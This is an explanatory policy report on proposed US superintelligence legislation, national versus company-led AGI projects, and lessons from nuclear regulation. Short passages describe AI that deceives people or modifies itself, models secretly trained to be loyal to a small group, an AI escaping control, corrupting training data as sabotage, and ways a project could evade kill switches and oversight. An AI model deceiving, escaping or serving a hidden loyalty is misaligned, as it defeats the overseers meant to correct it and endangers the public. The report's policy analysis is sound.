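Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September. It would ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as either a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

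The first definition became narrower before the bill reached Congress. The definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office released earlier that month, covered any system that could "match" people across "a broad range" of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A strict official might have applied that to models already on sale. The newer wording makes this less likely, but somebody still has to decide which tasks count and how to measure them.

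The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the July FRONTIER Act, so the pause would reach smaller developers. The pause would begin at once and end when the new department had a full staff and clear rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The Senate could therefore prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, or Congress could by failing to fund it, without voting to do so.

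After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, help design biological weapons or change their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban on deception will be difficult to apply, because researchers can get many existing models to deceive people in some test, so a literal reading could ban much of the industry's output.

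People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face legal action to dissolve them permanently, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders's office compares the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Some people who share the sponsors' fears think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

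### What the proposals would spend

Regulation also costs public money, mostly for people who can examine models. In June, Trahan and Obernolte combined safety rules and public investment in one draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029. It would also have required the Energy Department and two federal science agencies to set up a programme for public and private laboratories to evaluate AI systems together (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*).

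CAISI would receive $300 million over three years, which is not much for the task. By comparison, the July FRONTIER Act classes a developer as "large" only after it has spent $1 billion on AI in the same length of time.

The draft also shows the same lawmakers wanting both to promote and to regulate AI. It covered federal AI research funding, teacher training and workforce programmes as well as safety. The sponsors split it up, partly because as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, while the safety rules went to another committee as the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December, but the split lets Congress pass the research money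 without the safety rules.

The November announcement of the SAFE AI Act did not include a cost estimate for its new oversight. According to Sanders's summary, the ban would create a cabinet department and a scientific advisory board, but the summary mentions no public compute or safety research fund. Sanders addresses public ownership in a separate plan for the government to take shares in AI companies.

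Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would charge AI companies fees for permission to operate and use the money to fund a federal authority that managed testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the proposal as a framework that she has not yet introduced as a bill. The fees would spare the regulator annual budget fights, but its income would then depend on having companies to charter.

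### If rivals do not slow down

Opponents of regulation say it would hold back American companies while Chinese ones carried on. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, complained about 50 different sets of state laws and warned that the United States might regulate itself "into falling behind China". But she co-sponsored the June draft, which includes federal reporting duties.

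Supporters of regulation have several answers to the objection that it would slow companies racing China, and some are weak. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte stresses that the FRONTIER Act's duties depend on research spending, so smaller innovators could get on with their work. That doesn't help much, because the companies racing China are the largest ones. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", as quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Testing may well build trust that helps a company sell its products, but this doesn't show that it would take no time.

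A better reply is that a country gains little from building superintelligence first if it then loses control of the system or China can steal it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks theft may already have given China fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. He suggests that Congress could make companies prevent such theft before they train more powerful models. This rule would slow the companies down but might still increase the American lead.

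This reply works best for rules that delay companies by less time than the country's lead. Trump himself says that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot", which would leave room for a month or two of testing. The reply is a poor defence of a pause with no fixed end. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls against foreign superintelligence, but the domestic pause would start whether or not China agreed.

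### Voters, the new Congress and the veto

Voters seem willing to accept slower progress. Wiblin reports that about 80% of Americans, and nearly as large a share of Republicans, would keep government safety rules for AI even if they slowed development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He doesn't name a pollster or give the full questions or sample sizes, so the figures are better evidence of general opinion than of support for any particular bill. People might also answer differently if the question mentioned falling behind China.

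Exit polls from the November midterm elections are even harder to interpret. In one, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. But the question asked about AI and data centres together, so voters angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as voters afraid of superintelligence, and only the latter have an obvious reason to care about the MONITOR Act.

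The election gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, four Republicans would have to join them. That looks achievable. Wiblin names three Republican senators who have already pushed for action on AI: Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn.

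A presidential veto is a much bigger obstacle. Overriding one takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could win that many votes without another AI incident at least as shocking as this summer's.

The White House has opposed even mild rules. In a February letter to Republican leaders in Utah, it said it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. The letter came before the summer's break-ins, and the administration has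 since asked developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. Trump might be less hostile to a bill that turned his own requests into law, although in September he still called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax".

Congress can do some things without overriding a veto. Wiblin suggests adding money for CAISI to the annual defence bill, which presidents find hard to veto, and making company staff testify under oath about their safety tests. He doesn't think this would be enough. He believes companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027, before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect, even if Congress passed it on its first day back.

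## Would one national project be safer than several regulated companies?

If companies could fully automate AI research in 2027, as Wiblin believes, officials might not want to wait until 2028 for new safety standards. They could instead move the country's most advanced AI work into one national project and ban it elsewhere. The project would have no domestic competitor to race, and one order could stop it. But whoever gave the orders would control an extremely powerful technology, and there would be no rival American laboratory to catch them misusing it.

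Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare the two options in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. In what they call a rough research note, they say it is "very unclear" whether merging the West's AGI projects would do good or harm. Their best guess is that it would do harm, mainly by concentrating power.

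Several regulated companies are a harder alternative for a national project to beat on safety than an unregulated race. For example, companies might need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. The government could also make the leading company offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Or the leader might have to sell its competitors the weights of models that took a tenth as much effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better algorithms) as its best one, so that it couldn't get too far ahead.

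Two years later, none of this is federal law and nobody has built a national project, so the comparison is hypothetical. Hadshar and Davidson expect good versions of the two to go together, since both need a competent government. They also think that how well either option is carried out matters much more than which one is chosen.

### Racing between American companies

Hadshar and Davidson expect that merging companies into one project would reduce racing less than it might seem, because teams inside the project could still race each other. Competition can even improve safety, because companies look for flaws in their rivals' products, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer systems if customers want them and can recognise them.

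Customers will often struggle to judge how safe an AI system is. Someone who uses a chatbot can tell whether it is rude, but not whether it would misbehave if it ran a company's computer network. If competition alone were making AI safe enough, the heads of the leading companies would have had little reason to endorse a slower pace in September.

A single project has a clearer advantage in deciding when to stop, as Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Companies have published thresholds at which they would halt work, but competition undermines these commitments. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, let the company relax its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A government project could set one list of thresholds without worrying that the least careful developer would gain. But a law could also apply one list to every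 company.

### A larger lead over China

Pooling every American company's chips might speed up American AI development. This could make the world safer, because a country with a larger lead is less likely to be overtaken if it slows down later. Hadshar and Davidson think the best time to slow down is between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human survival and safety work is especially valuable.

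As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that separate American companies would reach human-level AI in 24 months and China in 30, giving America a six-month lead. Suppose also that a national project would get there four months sooner than the companies.

| | America arrives | China arrives | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| National project, no Chinese response | Month 20 | Month 30 | 10 months |
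| National project, China gains 4 months | Month 20 | Month 26 | 6 months |
| National project, China gains 8 months | Month 20 | Month 22 | 2 months |

The new lead is the old lead plus America's gain minus China's gain. It is also the longest that America could stop for safety work without China catching up. Suppose the old lead was six months, a national project added four, and researchers needed five months to make sure they could control the new system. If China gained nothing, the ten-month lead would give them twice the time they needed. If China gained four months, the lead would still be six months. If it gained eight, the lead would be only two months, and the researchers' bosses would be tempted to skip the remaining three months of work.

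When China also gains four months, the lead is unchanged, but both countries reach human-level AI four months earlier. That leaves everyone less time to study the risks beforehand and Congress less time to pass a law.

Even if China does not respond, the project creates no extra time overall, because China still arrives in month 30. It moves four months of safety work from before human-level AI to after it. If the project's leaders do pause, that could be an improvement, because researchers could study the dangerous system directly and use it to help with their work.

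Hadshar and Davidson doubt that one national project would be safer. A government that had set up the project to beat China might find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. A law that made separate companies spend two months of a six-month lead on testing would do more for safety than a national project that had a ten-month lead but used none of it for safety work.

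They also expect China to respond by merging its own AI efforts or trying to slow America down, perhaps with a blockade of Taiwan. More bureaucracy and less innovation could also use up some of America's four months. They admit that all this is a guess. China might lack the chips to speed up much, and then a single national project would look better.

### Theft

A stolen model can wipe out a lead overnight. A single project would give spies fewer targets, and it could draw on the government's best protection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China had a 50% chance of stealing the best model from separate companies but only a 25% chance of stealing it from a national project. If theft reduced the lead to nothing, the companies' six-month lead would average three months. A project with a six-month lead would average four and a half, so better security could justify it even if China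 had matched its extra speed. A project with a two-month lead would average only one and a half months, less than the companies' three.

Those odds would probably change once the project existed. Hadshar and Davidson think it would attract more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. Government-backed security for several companies might be enough, although Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that they aren't security experts and that this might prove impossible.

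They conclude that one project would probably do more to keep models from terrorists and weaker states than from China. Most thieves would give up if models were harder to steal, but China has the skill to keep trying and would want them even more. The benefit would therefore be less misuse of stolen models rather than a longer lead.

### Concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson come down against a single project because they worry about the concentration of power. Competition restrains a company whatever its leaders want. Experts at rival companies can recognise dangerous or dishonest behaviour in its models. The company also has to sell its best systems to keep up, so people outside it get powerful AI too. A single project could keep its best models to itself. It would probably also be closer to the White House, since a president has limited attention to divide among AI developers.

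The worst case is a coup. A small group might secretly train models to be loyal to them, and with no competing projects, fewer outside experts would be able to discover it.

The project's designers could try to make up for the lack of competition by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan they consider nearly strong enough. A company shares its technology because it would otherwise lose customers, whereas a project would share it because of a policy that its leaders could change.

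Private control can also concentrate power. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Company heads also decide alone to release models that could eventually harm millions of people.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which the first organisation to build AGI soon has superintelligence and effectively becomes the world's government. A private company is the least likely kind of organisation to get that far, because its own government has far more force, can monitor its work and can take it over. No one in the country has comparable power over a government's own project.

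Even so, Forethought thinks the scenario is a reason to prefer a government-led project, ideally one that several democracies run together. Like Aschenbrenner, it fears a chief executive controlling a superintelligence, because company boards were not designed to restrain someone with that much power. It also expects the government to step in eventually, and thinks a project begun that way would be rushed and exclude other countries. A company is easier to stop than a government, but if neither is stopped, the company may produce the worse result.

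The answer depends partly on how dangerous AI itself is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a higher risk of dictatorship to have a project that could stop development.

But not everyone who fears misaligned AI supports a national project. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the current path of AI development. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high both in a US national project and in the present system of lightly supervised companies. They think a national project would reduce misuse but raise the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime.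 They would rather build the means to halt frontier AI development worldwide. Their ratings don't settle Hadshar and Davidson's question, because they don't cover strictly regulated companies.

### Sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect other governments to attack an American project. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They call the 2024 commission's proposal a bid for a "strategic monopoly" and consider it destabilising. If America built a superintelligence, China would be in danger whether or not America kept control of it, so China would have a reason to intervene.

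They describe a series of escalating steps a rival could take against the project. Spies would first find out what it was doing. Insiders or hackers might then secretly corrupt the training data so that the finished model performed worse than expected. If that failed, the rival could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or a nearby power station. The last steps would be missile strikes and a wider conflict, though they think missiles would probably be unnecessary. The project would be easy to see by satellite and would employ many Chinese nationals. Moving it underground could make construction take three to five times as long.

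Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists and could be stable, because no country would pursue a monopoly if it expected others to sabotage the attempt.

If they are right, regulated companies are not safe from sabotage either. They describe several corporate efforts to build superintelligence as "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way, and an American company on the verge of superintelligence would alarm Beijing whoever owned it. A national project would differ by openly declaring the government's aims and by putting much of the country's work in one place, where a single attack could do more damage.

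Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that China would go to war. America has nuclear weapons, cyberattacks might not be enough, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A country seems unlikely to attack a nuclear power over what looks like ordinary computing. But they think leaders might take the risk if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Barnett and Scher add that the threat of sabotage restrains countries only while they can see and damage each other's projects.

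### Why winning the race might not help

The case for racing assumes that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational enough to know this. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions in *The Manhattan Trap* and argue that, if they are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

A rational rival would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project finished. Rivals that didn't understand what superintelligence meant would have no such reason to attack, but they wouldn't be racing either, so America would have no reason to race. America could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres and power supply would probably reveal it. A rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that America had no time for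 caution. Spying would not solve the problem, because a rival that could steal the work would keep up with America, and one that couldn't would have more reason to attack.

If the project survived all that, it would still have to control the AI it built. An AI that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped. It would give a decisive advantage only if it had improved very fast, which would leave little time to develop controls. And if the project kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China.

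Katzke and Futerman think governments can avoid the race because each would prefer that nobody raced. In their made-up scores, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, so a country would need only a little trust in its rival, which fairly crude inspections might provide.

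The result is very sensitive to the score for winning alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, holding back would be better only if the rival was more likely than not to hold back too. If it were 12, racing would be better however trustworthy the rival was. People who want to race think a lone winner would get to shape the world, while Katzke and Futerman think it would probably face a war, a rogue machine or a dictator. Katzke and Futerman accept that fear could still drive a rational government to race. For example, America might think it had a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but that there was a 20% chance China would build one if America didn't. If it considered the two outcomes equally bad, it would go ahead.

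Katzke and Futerman's objection is to racing, which a country can also do with private companies. It applies most directly to the kind of project that the commission and Aschenbrenner proposed, which aimed to build advanced AI first. A single project with a different aim might even make restraint easier, since foreign inspectors would have fewer places to watch.

### The reply that a race exists anyway

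Supporters of a national project can argue that the race has already begun, so it is too late for restraint and all that matters is who wins. The companies are clearly racing, but, as Lovely and Ball pointed out, the commission offered little evidence that China's government was. Rendall and colleagues add that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Washington has also repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it were in a race for survival.

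They worry that China might start racing if it came to believe that America already was. In the worked example, that response would cut a ten-month lead to two months. If a government assumes that China will race anyway, it can't count the whole four months as a gain, because a China that was already racing would probably respond to the new project.

Aschenbrenner replies that a "healthy lead" would let America give up some of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China wouldn't start a war in the meantime, and that America could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable consequences. It also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

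That last objection also applies to regulated companies. A president who wouldn't let a national project pause probably wouldn't order a company to pause either. The difference is that Congress could pass a law requiring a company to pause, and the president would then have to persuade a court or Congress to lift the requirement.

### Building caution into the project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a national project is a good idea. She asks what it would need if the government went ahead, and proposes seven features:

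- duties to report dangerous abilities quickly, with protection for staff who object
- rules for pausing the work
- a board that can veto major steps
- an internal auditor and a separate team that estimates the risk
- an office that follows rivals' progress and plans for crises
- research on how to verify an international agreement
- limits on how far AI systems may take over the research

The pause rules are the most concrete. Any member of the technical staff who saw an imminent danger could halt a training run at once, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production. Extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt.

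The project would need the board's permission at set points, such as before training a model, before letting its own researchers use it, and before giving it access to more systems. At each point the engineers would have to make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the next step was safe enough. If they couldn't, the work would stop. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks long pauses are likely, because it may become possible to train very advanced models before anyone can write a convincing safety case for them.

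One proposal is to keep the office that watches rivals separate from the people building the AI, so that nobody could exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to take too many risks.

The board would oversee the project from inside, much as the MONITOR Act's regulator would oversee companies from outside. Its members would be civilian experts, and Congress would give it a legal veto. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which inspects American nuclear weapons sites but can only make recommendations. Her board would judge only technical safety, which limits its power but also means it could not object to what the government did with a safe model. Her study does not cover the wider problem of concentrated power, although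 that was Hadshar and Davidson's main reason for opposing a single project.

### Sharing the project with other countries

If the danger is that one government would control superintelligence, several governments could control it jointly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a detailed version of this, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. It tentatively calls such a project the most desirable feasible option, but raises the concerns that it could be too bureaucratic and that well-regulated companies might concentrate less power.

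The founders would be America, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work and pay for much larger training runs than the companies would manage alone. Members would agree to get the project's approval before using more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model outside it. That limit is ten times the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act, which requires paperwork rather than permission. Non-members that also stopped frontier training would get a share of the profits, access to the project's models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

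America would hold 52% of the equity and could make ordinary decisions alone. The other founders would hold 15%, and 10% would go to countries in good standing. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what principles to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The second condition is the important one. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, America would have 52 votes out of 77, just over two-thirds, but it would still need five of the other eight founders to agree.

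In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a model in which people and governments worldwide, including those of rival countries, could buy shares on the stock market in one or more AGI companies, probably American. A single country might own up to 20%. The American government would still regulate the companies and could stop them from training or selling a dangerous model, but it would promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom thinks this would give China's elite a reason to want the company to succeed, and make them somewhat less eager to race or sabotage it.

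He argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, which would leave 95.8% of humanity without a share. He estimates a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, of about 0.96 for a national project and 0.90 to 0.92 for his model, based on who owns shares today. Both figures are very high, and people with no savings would still have no vote under his model.

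Bostrom takes no side on whether one company or several would be better. He notes that when several compete, one company's refusal to sell a harmful product may just leave the business to another, so government rules matter more. But he shares Aschenbrenner's doubt that ordinary rule-making could keep up, and suggests holding regular meetings with a government task force or placing officials inside the companies.

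His plan has a tension that he only partly resolves. He wants it to be hard for a president to seize the company, and it becomes harder the more investors around the world stand to lose. But those investors would also have reason to resist an expensive safety order, and might call a long shutdown expropriation.

### Which checks would survive

All these designs depend on someone being able to make a powerful project obey. A check on the project is likely to survive only if outsiders control something the project needs and can't easily replace.

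| Check | Why the project would obey at first | How it could fail later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can halt training | It needs their skills | AI systems do most of the research |
| The board can veto a step | The law, the courts and the president back the board | The president tells staff to ignore it |
| Congress controls the budget | It needs money for more chips | It earns enough from its AI, or has enough chips |
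| Companies sell adapted versions of its models | Its own policy says so | Its leaders change the policy |
| Foreign partners hold kill switches and parts of the weights | It can't run the model without them | It disables the switches or copies the weights while the model is running |
| Foreign suppliers control chipmaking machines | It needs new chips to grow | It has enough chips already, or makes its own |

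The checks written into the project's rules are the weakest. Staff powers would be stronger early on, but would weaken just as automated research made the project most dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse's limits on automation would help to preserve those powers, if the board could enforce the limits.

The technical and foreign checks would last longer because they don't depend on American officials restraining themselves. Forethought designed the kill switches and divided weights in case America tried to take over. But half of the international project's computing power would be on American soil, where soldiers could reach it. A model usually has to be decrypted before it can run, so splitting the stored weights wouldn't necessarily protect a copy in use. The Netherlands and Japan would have steadier leverage because they supply chipmakers with machines and materials, but threatening to withhold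 these wouldn't affect the chips America already had.

Regulated companies face a stronger outside check than a national project would, because the government that inspects them also has the courts and the police. The weakness of this arrangement is that, in a crisis, the government could turn several companies into one project without buying any of them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, on a literal reading, the Defense Production Act might let a president claim so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers dispute this. Congress could rule this out by limiting the act now, while the companies are still separate.

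## Can a government police a technology that it also promotes or runs?

A government that inspects frontier AI may also fund, buy or build it, whether the technology stays with several companies or moves into one national project. The United States combined these roles in nuclear energy for 28 years. Congress then gave oversight of civilian uses to a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and left the military side largely unchanged.

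### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members. From January 1947 the commission owned every reactor in the country and controlled the technical information about them. Its main job was to build nuclear weapons. Congress also made it responsible for the safety of its own plants and left the commissioners to write the standards and judge whether the plants met them.

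The commission had expert advisers but could ignore them. In 1948 one of its panels warned that burying radioactive waste, storing it in tanks or dumping it at sea would present "the gravest of problems" if this went on for decades. It did, and the weapons sites ended up with millions of gallons of highly radioactive liquid in tanks that had still not been treated, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009).

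In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors, because President Eisenhower and the congressional committee on atomic energy wanted a commercial nuclear power industry. The commission now had to build weapons, encourage companies to use nuclear power, and license the companies that did. A legal duty to both promote and regulate an industry is called a dual mandate. The commission put most of its attention and money into weapons and promotion, according to *Containing the Atom*, a history available from the NRC.

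The commission's treatment of accident costs shows how promotion affected safety. Utilities did not want to build nuclear plants while a single accident could bankrupt them. The commission backed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required reactor owners to buy $60 million of private insurance and committed the government to cover up to $500 million more. A study for the commission, published the same year, had put the property damage from the worst imaginable accident at up to $7 billion. The act gave companies the confidence to build, but it also weakened their financial incentive to prevent a disaster. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule tries to create that incentive for AI developers.

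Reactors soon grew much larger, and in 1964 and 1965 the commission's experts revised the estimate to a worst case of as many as 45,000 deaths. The commission did not publish the revision, partly because it feared turning the public against nuclear power, and the figures came out only in 1973.

Emergency cooling caused a bigger dispute. Utilities had eight reactors on order in 1965 and 52 by November 1966, and the commission's regulators had to decide whether the cooling systems in the new plants would work if a pipe broke. They depended for research on the division that developed reactors, whose head, Milton Shaw, preferred to spend the money on a new type of reactor. When engineers in Idaho tested a small model of an emergency system, most of the water escaped before it could cool the core. The commission wrote interim rules and held public hearings on them from January 1972 to July 1973.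 Some researchers from its own laboratories testified that the rules were too weak.

The commissioners had some concern for safety. In 1961 they gave the regulatory staff a separate director, in 1962 they issued formal rules on where companies could put reactors, and in 1963 they moved the regulatory staff to a different building. In 1973 a new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division. Offenhauer thinks that by then the commission was a far more stringent regulator than in the 1950s.

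But the same five commissioners still oversaw both the regulators and the promoters. According to the NRC's *History*, the aim was to protect the public "without imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". Any regulator has to consider costs, but the commission had to decide what was excessive for an industry that it also wanted to grow. Outsiders could not tell whether it had approved a plant because the plant was safe or because it wanted more plants. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whose committee handled the bill to break up the commission, said it was hard to tell "where the commission ends and the industry begins".

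President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the two agencies it created opened on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025). The NRC took over civilian nuclear safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over weapons and research, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

The split removed the conflict of interest but did not immediately change how anyone worked, because the NRC inherited the old commission's regulatory staff and rules intact. In March 1979 about half the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found signs that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The NRC stationed inspectors at every site it licensed and gave much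 more attention to operators' training only after the accident.

Two later separations also followed disasters. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's core mission. The agency still relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification of the 737 MAX, which crashed twice in 2018 and 2019 and killed 346 people. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore sites to oil companies, collected royalties from them and inspected their rigs. It had a reason to keep the oil flowing, because idle wells brought in no royalties. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers, the department divided leasing, royalty collection and inspections among three offices.

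### The state's own weapons plants

Congress never gave nuclear weapons plants a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required private reactors to have licences but exempted the government's, and the two came to be overseen differently. To license a private plant, the commission had to write standards it could defend in public. Citizens could demand hearings, comment on new rules and challenge decisions in court. At the weapons plants, officials put safety orders into contracts with the companies that ran them, and could change those orders without telling the public.

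Contractors tended to treat these orders as goals to reach eventually. Officials could in theory cancel a contract, but they needed the bombs, and few of their staff were qualified to inspect the work. A government that depended on a handful of AI companies for a national project would have the same difficulty.

The Department of Energy inherited this system. In 1981, two years after Three Mile Island, an internal review led by John Crawford found that the department had no coordinated programme for applying the accident's lessons to its own reactors. The department also lagged behind private industry in setting operator training requirements. It was then under orders to expand weapons production, and the plants put off maintenance to keep up.

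Outsiders began to change this by using ordinary law. Documents made public in 1983 showed that the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury. Environmental groups sued the Department of Energy, which argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its waste from state regulation. A federal judge rejected that argument in April 1984 but awarded no damages, because the plant served national defence and the department had promised to clean up.

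Rocky Flats, a US Energy Department factory near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. In June 1989 two other federal agencies, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, raided it to look for evidence of crimes. Rockwell, the contractor that ran the plant, pleaded guilty to environmental offences in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, less than the Energy Department had paid it in bonuses. Prosecutors charged no Energy Department officials.

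By the time of the raid, Congress had decided that the weapons plants needed outside supervision. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 frightened the public, Senator John Glenn proposed a safety board to advise on preventing accidents. Under his proposal, the energy secretary could reject the board's advice only with the president's agreement. Defence officials feared that a strict board would shut down old plants over minor risks and leave the country unable to make weapons, and some called full regulation "unilateral disarmament".

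The compromise was the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in September 1988. It has five members, all nuclear safety experts, and Congress originally allowed it up to 100 staff. It can inspect sites, demand documents and summon witnesses. When it makes a formal recommendation, the energy secretary must reply within a fixed time but may reject it. A rejection goes to Congress, and the president becomes involved only in urgent cases. The board reviews the designs of new plants but cannot delay their construction.

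Offenhauer reports that energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in the board's first two decades. She wrote her history for the board, under an agreement with the Library of Congress, so it is probably favourable to the board. Accepting a recommendation is also easier than carrying it out. Still, her evidence suggests that experts who cannot give a department orders can influence it if it has to answer them publicly.

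That influence has limits. In Nevada, the government tests plutonium with high explosives in tunnels about 1,000 feet underground, without setting off a nuclear chain reaction. Officials have known since at least 1989 that geological faults cross the tunnels. In 2024 the board wrote to the energy secretary that nobody had established whether the faults could move in an earthquake, which might topple equipment onto an experiment and set it off. The department replied that it was making plans to investigate. By the spring of 2026 the board had seen no substantive action, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab*, although the department intends to enlarge the laboratory. A regulator with licensing powers could have refused to permit the expansion until somebody studied the faults.

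The DNFSB's *Our Mission and History* still describes the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of the weapons sites. A department that supervises itself can also cut the staff who do the supervising. At Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington state, the federal staff overseeing the cleanup fell from 305 to 209 in the 2025 fiscal year, mostly through the Trump administration's resignation scheme. Cary reports in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* that 29 of those who left were scientists and engineers whom the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, considered critical. Officials said the losses had not yet stopped any work.

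### Public and private facilities under the same law

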